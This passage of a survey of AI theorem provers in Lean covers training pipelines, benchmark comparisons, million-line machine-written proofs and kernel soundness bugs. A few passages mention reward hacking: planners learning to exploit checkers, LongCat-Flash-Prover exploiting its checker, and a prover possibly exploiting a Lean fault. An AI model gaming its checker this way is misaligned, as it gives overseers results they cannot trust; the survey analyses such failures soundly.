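In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover trained on a much larger scale. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe the training, which went roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, works through a theorem in ordinary language and writes a Lean sketch.
2. Each subgoal becomes a separate theorem, and a 7-billion-parameter prover tries to prove it. Using a small model keeps the many attempts affordable.
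3. The subgoals also join the problems for expert iteration, so the prover trains on pieces of theorems it can't yet prove whole.
4. The team selects problems that the small prover failed to prove directly but whose subgoals it closed completely. It assembles each full proof and attaches it to DeepSeek-V3's original reasoning. This yields a few hundred examples.
5. The team fine-tunes a 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and on the shorter proofs from expert iteration.
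6. Reinforcement learning follows, with 32 attempts at each of 256 problems per round and a reward of 1 or 0 from Lean.
7. The team trains a new 7-billion-parameter model on the large model's output from step 6, then gives it the same reinforcement learning.

In step 3, each subgoal appears in two versions, with and without the earlier subgoals as premises. Take the competition problem from the previous section, where 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number and a subgoal says that 42n divides 41n + 42. The two versions would look like this:

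```
theorem divides_alone (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n)
    (h₁ : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1) :
    42 * n ∣ 41 * n + 42 := by sorry

theorem divides_with_premise (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n)
    (h₁ : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1)
    (sum_eq : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ)
      = (41 * n + 42) / (42 * n)) :
    42 * n ∣ 41 * n + 42 := by sorry
```

If the prover has the premise, it can start from the sum already worked out in the sketch, but otherwise it has to add the fractions itself. Training on both versions gives the prover problems at several levels of difficulty between the easiest subgoal and the original theorem, which developers call a curriculum.

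A false premise makes every later subgoal provable. For example, setting a = 0.1 in the false subgoal from the first section gives a contradiction, from which anything follows. The false subgoal can't be proved, so the full theorem remains unproved. But Lean can still accept proofs of the later subgoals, and training on them could teach the prover to look for contradictions instead of doing the mathematics.

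Step 4 avoids this problem because every subgoal has to be proved. Sketches with subgoals that are false or too hard for the small prover never reach the large model. Checking with Lean therefore selects good plans as well as good proofs. But Lean doesn't check the informal reasoning that accompanies each proof, which may contain mistakes, as many of the drafts in Draft, Sketch, and Prove did.

After the fine-tuning in step 5, the model often wrote proofs whose structure differed from the lemmas it had planned in its reasoning. Early in reinforcement learning, the team therefore added a reward for including all the planned lemmas in the final proof. Ren and colleagues report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they give no figures. The extra reward depends only on whether the proof follows the plan, so it also penalises a valid proof that takes a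 shortcut.

The finished model proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test set with 8,192 attempts per problem, and 82.4% with 32. It solved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts. That count excludes 13 more that only the small version solved, a surprising result that needs separate scrutiny. These were the best published results in the spring of 2025. Seed-Prover broke the PutnamBench record that July, and Seed-Prover 1.5 had reached 580 problems by December. Logical Intelligence reported 668 of 672 for its Aleph prover in early 2026 and had all 672 by late August.

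### Can a small prover match a large one?

Ren and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 and the 7-billion-parameter prover together solved 90.2% of the validation half of miniF2F, which they describe as nearly matching the 671-billion-parameter model's 91.0%. If so, splitting problems with a good general model could provide most of the benefit of a much larger trained prover.

However, the 91.0% is a cumulative score. The pair had solved 220 of the 244 validation problems by the end of the curriculum, and the large model then solved two of the remaining 24, bringing the total to 222. The result therefore could not have been lower than the pair's score. It is unknown how many of the 244 the large model would have solved by itself.

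The pair's 90.2% is also hard to interpret because the validation problems were part of the curriculum. The prover trained on their subgoals while trying to solve them, and a problem counted as solved whenever a proof was found. Lean checked all 220 proofs, so they are valid, but they don't show how well the pair would do on problems it hadn't trained on. The paper gives no score for the pair on the test half, which the team kept out of the curriculum.

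Hilbert provides better evidence for the same idea. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as prover, it solved 98.4% of the test half. The prover alone solves 82.0% with 8,192 attempts in its stronger mode, which plans the proof before writing any code. Hilbert used a stronger planner, so its result doesn't confirm the DeepSeek figure, but it shows that a small prover can solve nearly all of these problems with a good planner.

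### Rewards for planning

Training a planner is harder than training a prover because Lean can check that a theorem follows from the subgoals in a sketch, but not whether the sketch is any good. A planner rewarded only for passing that check could learn to write false subgoals, or to restate the theorem as its own subgoal. Developers therefore add another measure of quality. ProD-RL estimates each lemma's chance of being proved, and *Goedel-Code-Prover*, which works on programs, scores its splits on a graded scale. The sketch model in *Seed-Prover 1.5* earns a reward only if Lean accepts the sketch, the sketch has at least three lemmas, and a language model rates it highly after checking that each lemma looks true.

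These judgements can be wrong, and a planner may learn to exploit them, as LongCat-Flash-Prover exploited its checker. That would lead to more wasted sketches, but the kernel would still check every finished proof.

### Does a trained prover still need outside help with splitting?

Training can teach a single model to do some of the decomposition itself. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has one mode that writes Lean code directly and another that plans the proof in its reasoning first. The large model's output on miniF2F averages 762 tokens in the direct mode and 6,752 in the planning mode. With the same number of attempts, planning raised its score from 78.3% to 88.9% on the miniF2F test set and from 16 problems to 49 on PutnamBench.

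Even so, Lean sees only the finished file, so a mistake in one lemma still sinks the whole attempt.

LongCat-Flash-Prover allows a more direct test, because its developers trained one model both to sketch and to prove, then ran it in three ways. They allowed about 32 attempts per problem in each case:

| How the trained model works | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole proof at once | 84.4% | 4.9% |
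| Writes the whole proof and revises it using Lean's feedback | 90.2% | 10.4% |
| Writes a sketch, then proves each lemma using Lean's feedback | 93.9% | 28.9% |

The model is the same in every row, so training can't explain the differences. On the easier benchmark, sketching added less than four points to the score already reached with Lean's feedback, but on PutnamBench it nearly tripled the score. With a larger budget of up to 118 attempts, splitting difficult lemmas again raised the PutnamBench score from 31.7% to 41.5%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since attempting one lemma is less work than attempting a whole proof. But a gap this wide suggests that checking the pieces separately still helps a lot after training, especially on hard problems.

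Seed-Prover 1.5 falls between the two approaches. Its trained prover chooses its own lemmas within a single run, but Lean checks each one separately. The prover still solved far fewer PutnamBench problems without the outside planner, though it also had less compute in that test.

Splitting proofs from outside can also help during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* reports that models can learn to split proofs through reinforcement learning, and that proving theorems lemma by lemma lets training progress again after it has stalled. The lemmas provide new statements to train on. The method worked even with a 7-billion-parameter model.

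Stronger general models may reduce the need for elaborate procedures. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that the most capable of several agents solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that only alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

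## Comparisons with provers built in other ways

A basic agent matched a more elaborate one on the Erdős problems, so it is unclear how much the splitting procedure contributes to a recursive prover's success. Recursive provers also have strong models, large budgets and a proof checker, any of which could explain most of that success. Comparing them with provers that have the same advantages but divide the work differently helps to separate the causes.

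### Searching one tactic at a time

Tree search, which POETRY's baseline also used, builds a proof one tactic at a time. Lean rejects an invalid tactic immediately, so no later step can depend on it.

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning in Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Requena and colleagues give AlphaProof's PutnamBench score as 56%, almost the same as Hilbert's score in a single run.

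To choose which proof state to extend next, the program in *BFS-Prover* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the tactics leading to each state and picks the state with the highest score. This puts long branches at a disadvantage, because the product shrinks with every step. Two tactics with probability 0.5 each score 0.25, while ten score about 0.001. The program therefore adjusts each score for length, which Baba and colleagues note encourages exploration of deeper proofs.

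Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added a planner to this search in BFS-Prover-V2. The planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a list of `have` statements. Several copies of the prover work on the first statement until one proves it, then move on to the next. Each proved statement becomes a hypothesis for the rest. If the provers get stuck, the planner receives the statements proved so far and writes a new plan, often with smaller steps. Working on one statement at a time avoids wasting effort on later ones that a new plan would drop.

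With the same 32-billion-parameter prover, the planner raised the number of solved miniF2F test problems from 210 to 232. Xin and colleagues don't say how much computation went into either score, so some of the gain may come from extra search.

Their prover sees the proof state after every tactic, which seems to help it use Lean's powerful tactics. One miniF2F problem defines f(n) as n − 3 when n is at least 1,000 and as f(f(n + 5)) otherwise, and asks for a proof that f(84) = 997. The prover finished with a single `simp` command, which applies the two rules repeatedly. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, needed more than 2,000 lines to work through the values.

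### Aristotle

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that combines tree search with reasoning in ordinary language. The search divides its effort between moves that have worked well so far and moves it has hardly tried. A proof state counts as proved if any move from it succeeds, but a move that leaves several goals succeeds only if the search proves all of them. The search therefore picks the most promising move and then works on the hardest goal it leaves. It can also try to prove the negation of any goal.

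A recursive prover follows the same logic, since it needs only one sketch to succeed but must prove every subgoal in that sketch. Aristotle's moves can contain `sorry`, so a single move can be a small sketch. The two designs differ mainly in the size of the steps and in how the program chooses them.

Before the search begins, a language model writes an informal proof, restructures it as a series of lemmas with short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The search tries to prove the lemmas first and then the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the model is told which lemmas were proved and adds new ones. The informal proofs often contain mistakes. In one draft for Problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad, the model confused sequences that decrease at every step with sequences that decrease at some point. The system kept the main idea and fixed the error while formalizing the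 proof.

Aristotle solved the first five problems of that Olympiad, using a separate program for geometry. Seed-Prover eventually solved the same five by writing and revising whole proofs. For the Olympiad, Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies of the lemma system in parallel, and retrained the model on its own attempts at the problems. The result therefore can't show how much the informal lemmas contributed.

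### One plan, revised as a whole

When a subgoal fails, a recursive prover usually splits that subgoal and keeps the sketch above it. If the mistake is in the sketch, the prover may do a lot of useless work before returning to the sketch. *Goedel-Architect* argues that recursive splitting "can inefficiently loop on dead-end strategies" and presents a system designed to revise the entire plan.

The plan is a graph of definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem, which the team calls a blueprint. Each lemma lists the earlier results that its proof may use, and the prover working on it sees only those. The provers work on lemmas in parallel. When a prover fails, it returns either a formal disproof or a written diagnosis, in which it reports that the statement looks false or that the proof is too hard and suggests smaller lemmas. The planner then revises the graph and keeps the lemmas that are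 already proved.

For a 1971 Putnam problem, the planner proposed that every non-decreasing function f from the natural numbers to the integers that satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b) for all a and b has the form f(n) = nᵏ. The prover disproved this with the function that is always zero, and the next plan added the condition f(1) = 1. The prover disproved proposed lemmas on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

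To compare the designs fairly, Goedel-Architect's developers also ran Hilbert's procedure with the model they used for their own system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the miniF2F test set, with one run per problem, Hilbert solved 83.6% and Goedel-Architect 99.2%. Giving Hilbert the same tool-using prover as Goedel-Architect raised its score only to 84.4%. This is the most direct evidence against recursive splitting, but it comes from the developers of the competing system, and Hilbert's original version used a specialised prover alongside its general planner. The developers also didn't count how often Hilbert got stuck on a bad strategy.

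The costs differ even more. Goedel-Architect's PutnamBench run cost $294, and the team estimates that one run of Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost about $163,000. Most of that gap is probably due to model prices. On a sample of 200 problems, Goedel-Architect solved half within about 7 million tokens per problem, while Hilbert used an average of 24.4 million tokens per solved problem.

A good initial idea can matter more than further revision. Goedel-Architect failed to solve nine hard problems in 4 to 12 runs each. It solved all nine in a similar number of runs when its planner received an informal proof by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

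*MerLean-Prover* calls its procedure recursive, but the procedure also revises one shared plan. One agent edits the plan, another writes Lean, and a third checks whether statements are true, need splitting or no longer match the original. Changing a statement invalidates the results that depend on it. For Burnside's theorem, the plan grew from 6 statements to 32.

MerLean-Prover solved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a set at the level of PhD qualifying exams. OpenGauss, the best earlier open-source system, solved 8, and ordinary coding agents solved 3 to 5. The time limit was four hours, and one of MerLean-Prover's ten proofs took 4 hours 40 minutes, so it led OpenGauss by one theorem within the limit. On the four theorems with reported costs for both systems, MerLean-Prover spent $213 and OpenGauss spent $56.

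MerLean-Prover also solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, taking 789 minutes in total. Numina-Lean-Agent solved the same twelve in 3,889 minutes, but it ran every step in sequence.

### General models with a Lean tool

Requena and colleagues built a still simpler system, in which a general-purpose model writes a proof, Lean returns the errors, and the model keeps notes for its next attempt. On a sample of 100 PutnamBench problems, feedback from Lean improved the score most, followed by the notes and then by tools for searching Mathlib and the web. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system solved 54.7% of the full benchmark, 1.2 percentage points less than Hilbert solved in a single run with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

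In the same loop, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. Many of the Gemini models' failures had little to do with mathematics, since the models often tried to import parts of older versions of Lean's libraries.

*Numina-Lean-Agent* reports that ten independent attempts at one Putnam problem failed, but five rounds of revision with feedback solved it. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), the Agentic Proof Automation project gave the coding agent Claude Code a single tool for checking Lean files, and the agent completed 87% of 189 proof-engineering tasks.

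By late 2026, general models in simple loops did as well as specialised systems on some benchmarks. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) has 100 advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, and gives general models 40 turns with Lean and a Mathlib search tool. In the October results, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each solved all 100. Of the specialised systems, Aleph also solved all 100, at $9.35 per problem compared with $0.56 for Sonnet 5.5, and Aristotle solved 86.

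The test conditions favoured the specialised systems, so they don't explain the general models' success. Aleph and Aristotle could write separate helper lemmas, while the general models had to fit everything into one proof. Aristotle also used web search on 60 of the problems because Vals AI couldn't turn it off. However, the benchmark can't show which system is strongest when several score 100%.

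*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, mostly courses. The model receives a formal statement and an informal proof, and often has to build theory that Mathlib lacks. There is no separate planner. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 281 tasks with a limit of $200 per task.

Access to the textbook's proof made little difference. Claude Opus 5 completed 204 tasks with it and 200 without it. Goedel-Architect gained much more from informal proofs, but it used a weaker model, and its team tried the proofs only on problems the system had already failed.

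Recursive splitting may also add less as models improve. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares Hilbert, run with two levels of splitting, with 32 direct attempts by the planner model alone on 303 problems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hilbert solved 107 problems and direct attempts solved 16. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hilbert solved 136 and direct attempts solved 116. The paper's own system solved 181 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It splits each theorem at most once and uses a library of fewer than 100 general lemmas that it learned from other problems.

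### What the comparisons hold fixed

Published scores usually differ in the model, the budget and the procedure at once. In this table, no two systems are matched on both model and budget:

| System | Planner or main model | Benchmark | Attempts or spending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Its own | PutnamBench | – | 56% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | miniF2F test | Cumulative | 95.1% |
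| Aristotle | Its own | 2025 Olympiad | Many parallel runs | 5 of 6 |
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PutnamBench | One run, 24.4 million tokens per solved problem | 55.9% |
| Aleph | Undisclosed | PutnamBench | $74 per solved problem | 100% |
| Goedel-Architect | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | PutnamBench | One plan, up to 16 revisions, $0.44 per problem | 75.6% |
| Requena and colleagues' loop | Claude Opus 4.5 | PutnamBench | One run, 4.2 million tokens per problem | 54.7% |
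| MerLean-Prover | Claude Opus 4.7 | FormalQualBench | $118 per solved problem | 10 of 23 |
| Plain loop | GPT-6 Astra | AutoformBench | Up to $200 per task | 82.4% |
| Plain loop | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | ProofBench | 40 turns, $0.56 per problem | 100% |

Budget figures are hard to compare because teams count attempts differently. According to Rute (2026), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, this is why Hilbert and Aleph have very different values of k on the PutnamBench leaderboard despite using similar approaches and amounts of computation. Token counts also differ between sources. Requena and colleagues estimate that Hilbert uses 1,880 million tokens per problem, 77 times the average that Hilbert's team reports for solved problems. The simple loop built by Requena and colleagues used a 450th as many tokens as Hilbert if their estimate is right, or a sixth as many if the reported average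 is right.

The next table contains only comparisons that keep something important the same:

| What varied | What stayed the same | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner / planner | Prover | miniF2F test | 86.1% / 95.1% |
| Hilbert / Goedel-Architect | Model, one run each | miniF2F test | 83.6% / 99.2% |
| Complete proofs / plain loop / Goedel-Architect | Model | 200 PutnamBench problems | 6.5% / 54.5% / 76.0% |
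| Direct attempts / Hilbert / DreamProver | Gemini 3.1 Pro as main model | 303 problems | 116 / 136 / 181 |
| Plain loop / Claude Code | Model, $200 limit | AutoformBench | 211 / 218 of 341 |
| Weakest / strongest of nine models | Loop, $200 limit | AutoformBench | 150 / 281 of 341 |
| No Lean feedback / Lean feedback | Model, $200 limit | 72 AutoformBench tasks | 4 / 43–44 |

Only the last three rows compare methods under a fixed budget. In the third row, the first two methods had 32 attempts per problem and Goedel-Architect had one, but the attempts weren't equally long. The plain loop needed several times as many tokens as Goedel-Architect to reach a similar score, so a good plan still helped this model at equal token use.

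In AutoformBench, changing the model had a much larger effect than replacing the plain loop with Claude Code. Opus 5 solved seven more tasks in Claude Code than in the plain loop. In 18 of the 20 cases where only Claude Code succeeded, the plain loop had used the same mathematical approach.

### Feedback from Lean

The last row of the table is the most direct test of the value of checking. Arnal and colleagues removed both tools that let a model run Lean while it worked, so the models could no longer use Lean to find and fix errors before they submitted a proof. The finished files were still graded with Lean, just as strictly. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 43 or 44 tasks to 4, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from between 36 and 38 to 1. Removing only the Mathlib search tool made almost no difference.

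Some of those errors weren't mathematical, since Lean also rejects wrong syntax and misspelled theorem names, which wouldn't matter in a proof written in English. The experiment shows that models need feedback to write Lean, but it doesn't show how often the feedback corrected a mistake in the argument.

Models run in a plain loop without a separate planner also split proofs. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 accepted solutions, 92.9% used lemmas the model had added itself, and 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas. The prompt told the models to build any missing theory, but not how to divide the work.

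Recursive provers, tree search, revisable plans and plain loops have all reached high scores, and all of them let a model test partial work in Lean before the final check. This is better evidence for checking along the way than for any one method of splitting a proof. Strong models also help explain the scores, since the choice of model changed the AutoformBench score by up to 131 tasks. But a strong model without Lean feedback solved very little, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 6.5% on PutnamBench when Lean checked only complete proofs, even with 32 attempts per problem.

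Most of these results rely on Lean's kernel to check proofs, but Vals AI's ProofBench also accepts proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code. Those proofs also depend on Lean's compiler being correct. An earlier version of the grader rejected them, and allowing them changed seven models' scores by one problem each.

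## Machine-written proofs of millions of lines and the errors a checker misses

The proofs in the previous sections run to hundreds or thousands of lines, so a patient expert could read any of them. In 2026, AI systems began to write formal proofs that nobody is likely to read in full. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that his project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days that is 26 times as long as the Kepler proof.

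The Fermat proof contains 29,511 separately stated theorems. If each independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 5%. For that chance to reach 99%, each theorem's chance of being wrong could be at most about one in three million.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so Claude's task was to write a known argument in Lean, along with much background theory that Mathlib lacked. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Dozens of Claude agents wrote everything else.

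The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Lean was checking their proofs throughout, so a checker alone doesn't keep a large project coordinated. But the accepted lemmas were valid, and the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate.

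The project succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind it, describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, with each statement on its own "card". An agent can prove a card by citing the statements of other cards, its children, before anyone has proved them. Prove2Me compiles that proof with `sorry` in place of the children's proofs, as in a proof sketch. Once agents have proved all the children, the platform marks the parent as proved too. Agents search the graph for open cards and work on many at once. A card's proof can also contain private helper lemmas, and there are about 533,000 of these, or 18 per card.

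Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, shows that the agents made many mistakes. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before work on it began. On the ninth day, a reviewer found that one statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and proved the whole branch in less than three hours. On the last day, a false lemma got past one reviewer, who had argued that a certain case was fine, but another agent calculated the case and found a counterexample. Then, 95 minutes before the proof was complete, an agent realised that it had approved a lemma by cancelling a map on the wrong side of an equation, which isn't allowed for that kind of map.

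These reviews saved work, but the result's correctness didn't depend on them, because the card of a false lemma could never have closed. Anthropic doesn't say how many false statements the agents wrote, so the run gives no value for q, the chance of a good sketch in the earlier calculation.

Checking cards one at a time can miss circular proofs. If card A's proof cites B and card B's proof cites A, each compiles separately, but together they prove nothing. The team therefore recompiled all the cards outside the platform and checked that the graph had no cycles. The next day it built the whole tree as a single Lean project, with a test that fails if any `sorry` remains or if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

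Because agents proved each card in isolation, they also produced a lot of duplication. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. After an upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

### Three more large proofs

Much less is public about how AI systems divided the other large proofs of 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A second version, posted within a week, had 76,000 lines. Line count is therefore a poor measure of how many steps an argument needs. Hales gives a milder example, in which pruning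 cut a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says that each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code. According to Xena, the file containing it imports more than 900 other files, with over 250,000 lines in total.

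OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. OpenAI describes how it organised the agents, but not how Astra divided the Lean proof.

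These cases are good evidence that a checker can keep errors under control in very long proofs, but poor evidence of how often the approach works, because teams rarely announce failed projects of this size. The Fermat team is unusual in having reported its failed attempts.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Kevin Buzzard leads a separate, human-run project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In his November post for Xena, he proposed asking four questions before trusting a result because "it was checked in Lean": whether the formal statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the axioms it should, and whether a second kernel accepts it.

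The month before, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were incomplete when the company published. A reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved its main theorem.

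OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because three manuscripts chosen at random would all have lacked Lean code roughly one time in five. If the same mistake affected all three, they count as a single case.

Compiling a very large proof takes unusual hardware. Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in principle delete his files, and his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

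The `#print axioms` command reveals a leftover `sorry` and also lists any axiom that a model has added to make its task easier. Ordinary Mathlib proofs rest on at most three axioms: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Quot.sound` (which governs how Lean groups objects it treats as the same) and `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice).

The list of axioms a proof uses can change when Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on a website that applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. A one-line proof about remainders used two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, with no edits to the file. The extra axiom is standard, and the theorem still means the same. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release. Thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files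 proved, which no kernel could have detected because kernels don't check the text of web pages.

A proof checked under only one version of Lean deserves caution, especially if it is surprising. Ren and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter model missed, even though the small model had learned from the large one's output. The small model may have picked up a useful technique or found a fault in the version of Lean that graded it. Both would earn the same reward in reinforcement learning. Recompiling the 13 proofs in a current Lean, listing their axioms and checking them with a second kernel would show which explanation is right. The more reliable score for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is therefore the 49 problems that the large model solved.

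### Which statements a person has to read

Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0, is a fairly safe mistake, because nobody can prove it and the failure may lead someone to find the error. The dangerous mistakes are statements that are true but too easy. Here is one, with "there exist" in place of "for all":

```
theorem looks_like_fermat : ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 ∧ a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
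  ⟨1, 1, 1, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

It means only that some numbers fail to satisfy the equation, which 1³ + 1³ ≠ 1³ proves. The proof uses no `sorry`, and every kernel will accept it. The misstated Erdős problems that Seed-Prover 1.5 proved contained mistakes of this kind.

Nobody has to read the intermediate statements among the 29,511 theorems, because a misstated lemma either still lets the final theorem be proved or stops the proof. The sketch in the first section, for 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, relied on the subgoal (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. If the planner writes 5/27 instead of 5/28, the new subgoal is true and easy to prove, but it no longer combines with the rest to give the theorem, so `linarith` fails and Lean rejects the sketch. If the planner instead writes (a − 5/28)² ≥ −1/1000, the subgoal is weaker than intended, but the sketch has enough slack that the theorem still follows. If the mistake makes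 the subgoal false, it cannot be proved.

The same mistake in the theorem statement itself can go undetected. Suppose the planner declares a as a natural number instead of a real number. Lean accepts the theorem, and the proof becomes almost trivial because the difficult values of a lie strictly between 0 and 5/14, where there are no whole numbers. No larger goal depends on the theorem, so the mistake doesn't cause a failure elsewhere. Only a person who compares the statement with the intended claim, or a program that compares it with a trusted formal version, will notice the error.

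Definitions matter in the same way if the final statement mentions them. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only natural numbers, addition and powers, so the person checking the statement has one line to read. Claude's proof also contains results named after Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell, but these cover only the cases the argument needs, and Anthropic quotes the project's warning not to cite them as the general theorems. Their narrowness can't weaken the final result, because the team also derived Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the proof. But anyone who uses one of these lemmas outside the project has to read it as a final statement.

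The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. The file with the statement imports 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. When Buzzard wrote his post, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. A formal statement of the unproved Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

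Buzzard argues that Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the classification theorem is stated correctly. If a wrong definition had dropped one of the sporadic groups from the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition on the list accidentally covered more groups than it should, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so a proof would not rule out that error.

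A program can make the comparison when a trusted formal statement already exists. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that develops Lean, offers a tool for this called comparator. For the Fermat proof, it confirmed that the theorem matched a statement in a short reference file that imports only Mathlib and that the proof used no extra axioms. It also replayed the entire proof through the kernel. When there is no trusted statement, people have to write or check one. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes a division of labour in which a person guides the definitions and statements while a model writes the code. Taylor, who works on differential equations, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that models had formalized his papers correctly. A typical paper of more than 100 pages in his field splits into five or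 six nearly independent parts, and he uses formal proofs as checkpoints to find mistakes in each part before he combines them.

Even an accurately formalized statement can be the wrong one to prove. OpenAI proved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result seems to qualify for the million-dollar Millennium Prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Comparing the Lean code with the official wording can't settle that kind of disagreement.

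### Bugs in the kernel

Containing errors depends entirely on the kernel. If even one of the 13 million lines exploited a kernel bug to prove a contradiction, the whole proof could be worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and the proof contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of one unusual kind of definition. Lean's normal front end would have caught the problem, so only a program that passed code straight to the kernel could exploit it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

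The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. The proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression Lean never inspected. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), comparator did not protect against the kernel bug either.

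Other faults came to light at about the same time, many of them with the help of AI models. The table combines de Moura's account with three sets of release notes, including the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026):

| Fault in Lean | How it came to light | Did nanoda accept a false proof that used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on July 22 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | – |
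| Fixed on July 28 (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes, in a week-old version |
| Several programming mistakes, fixed by August 1 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI specialised in cybersecurity | No |
| An error in reusing earlier results, fixed by August 21 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | No |
| A faulty test for whether a term is a proposition, fixed by August 21 | – | Yes |
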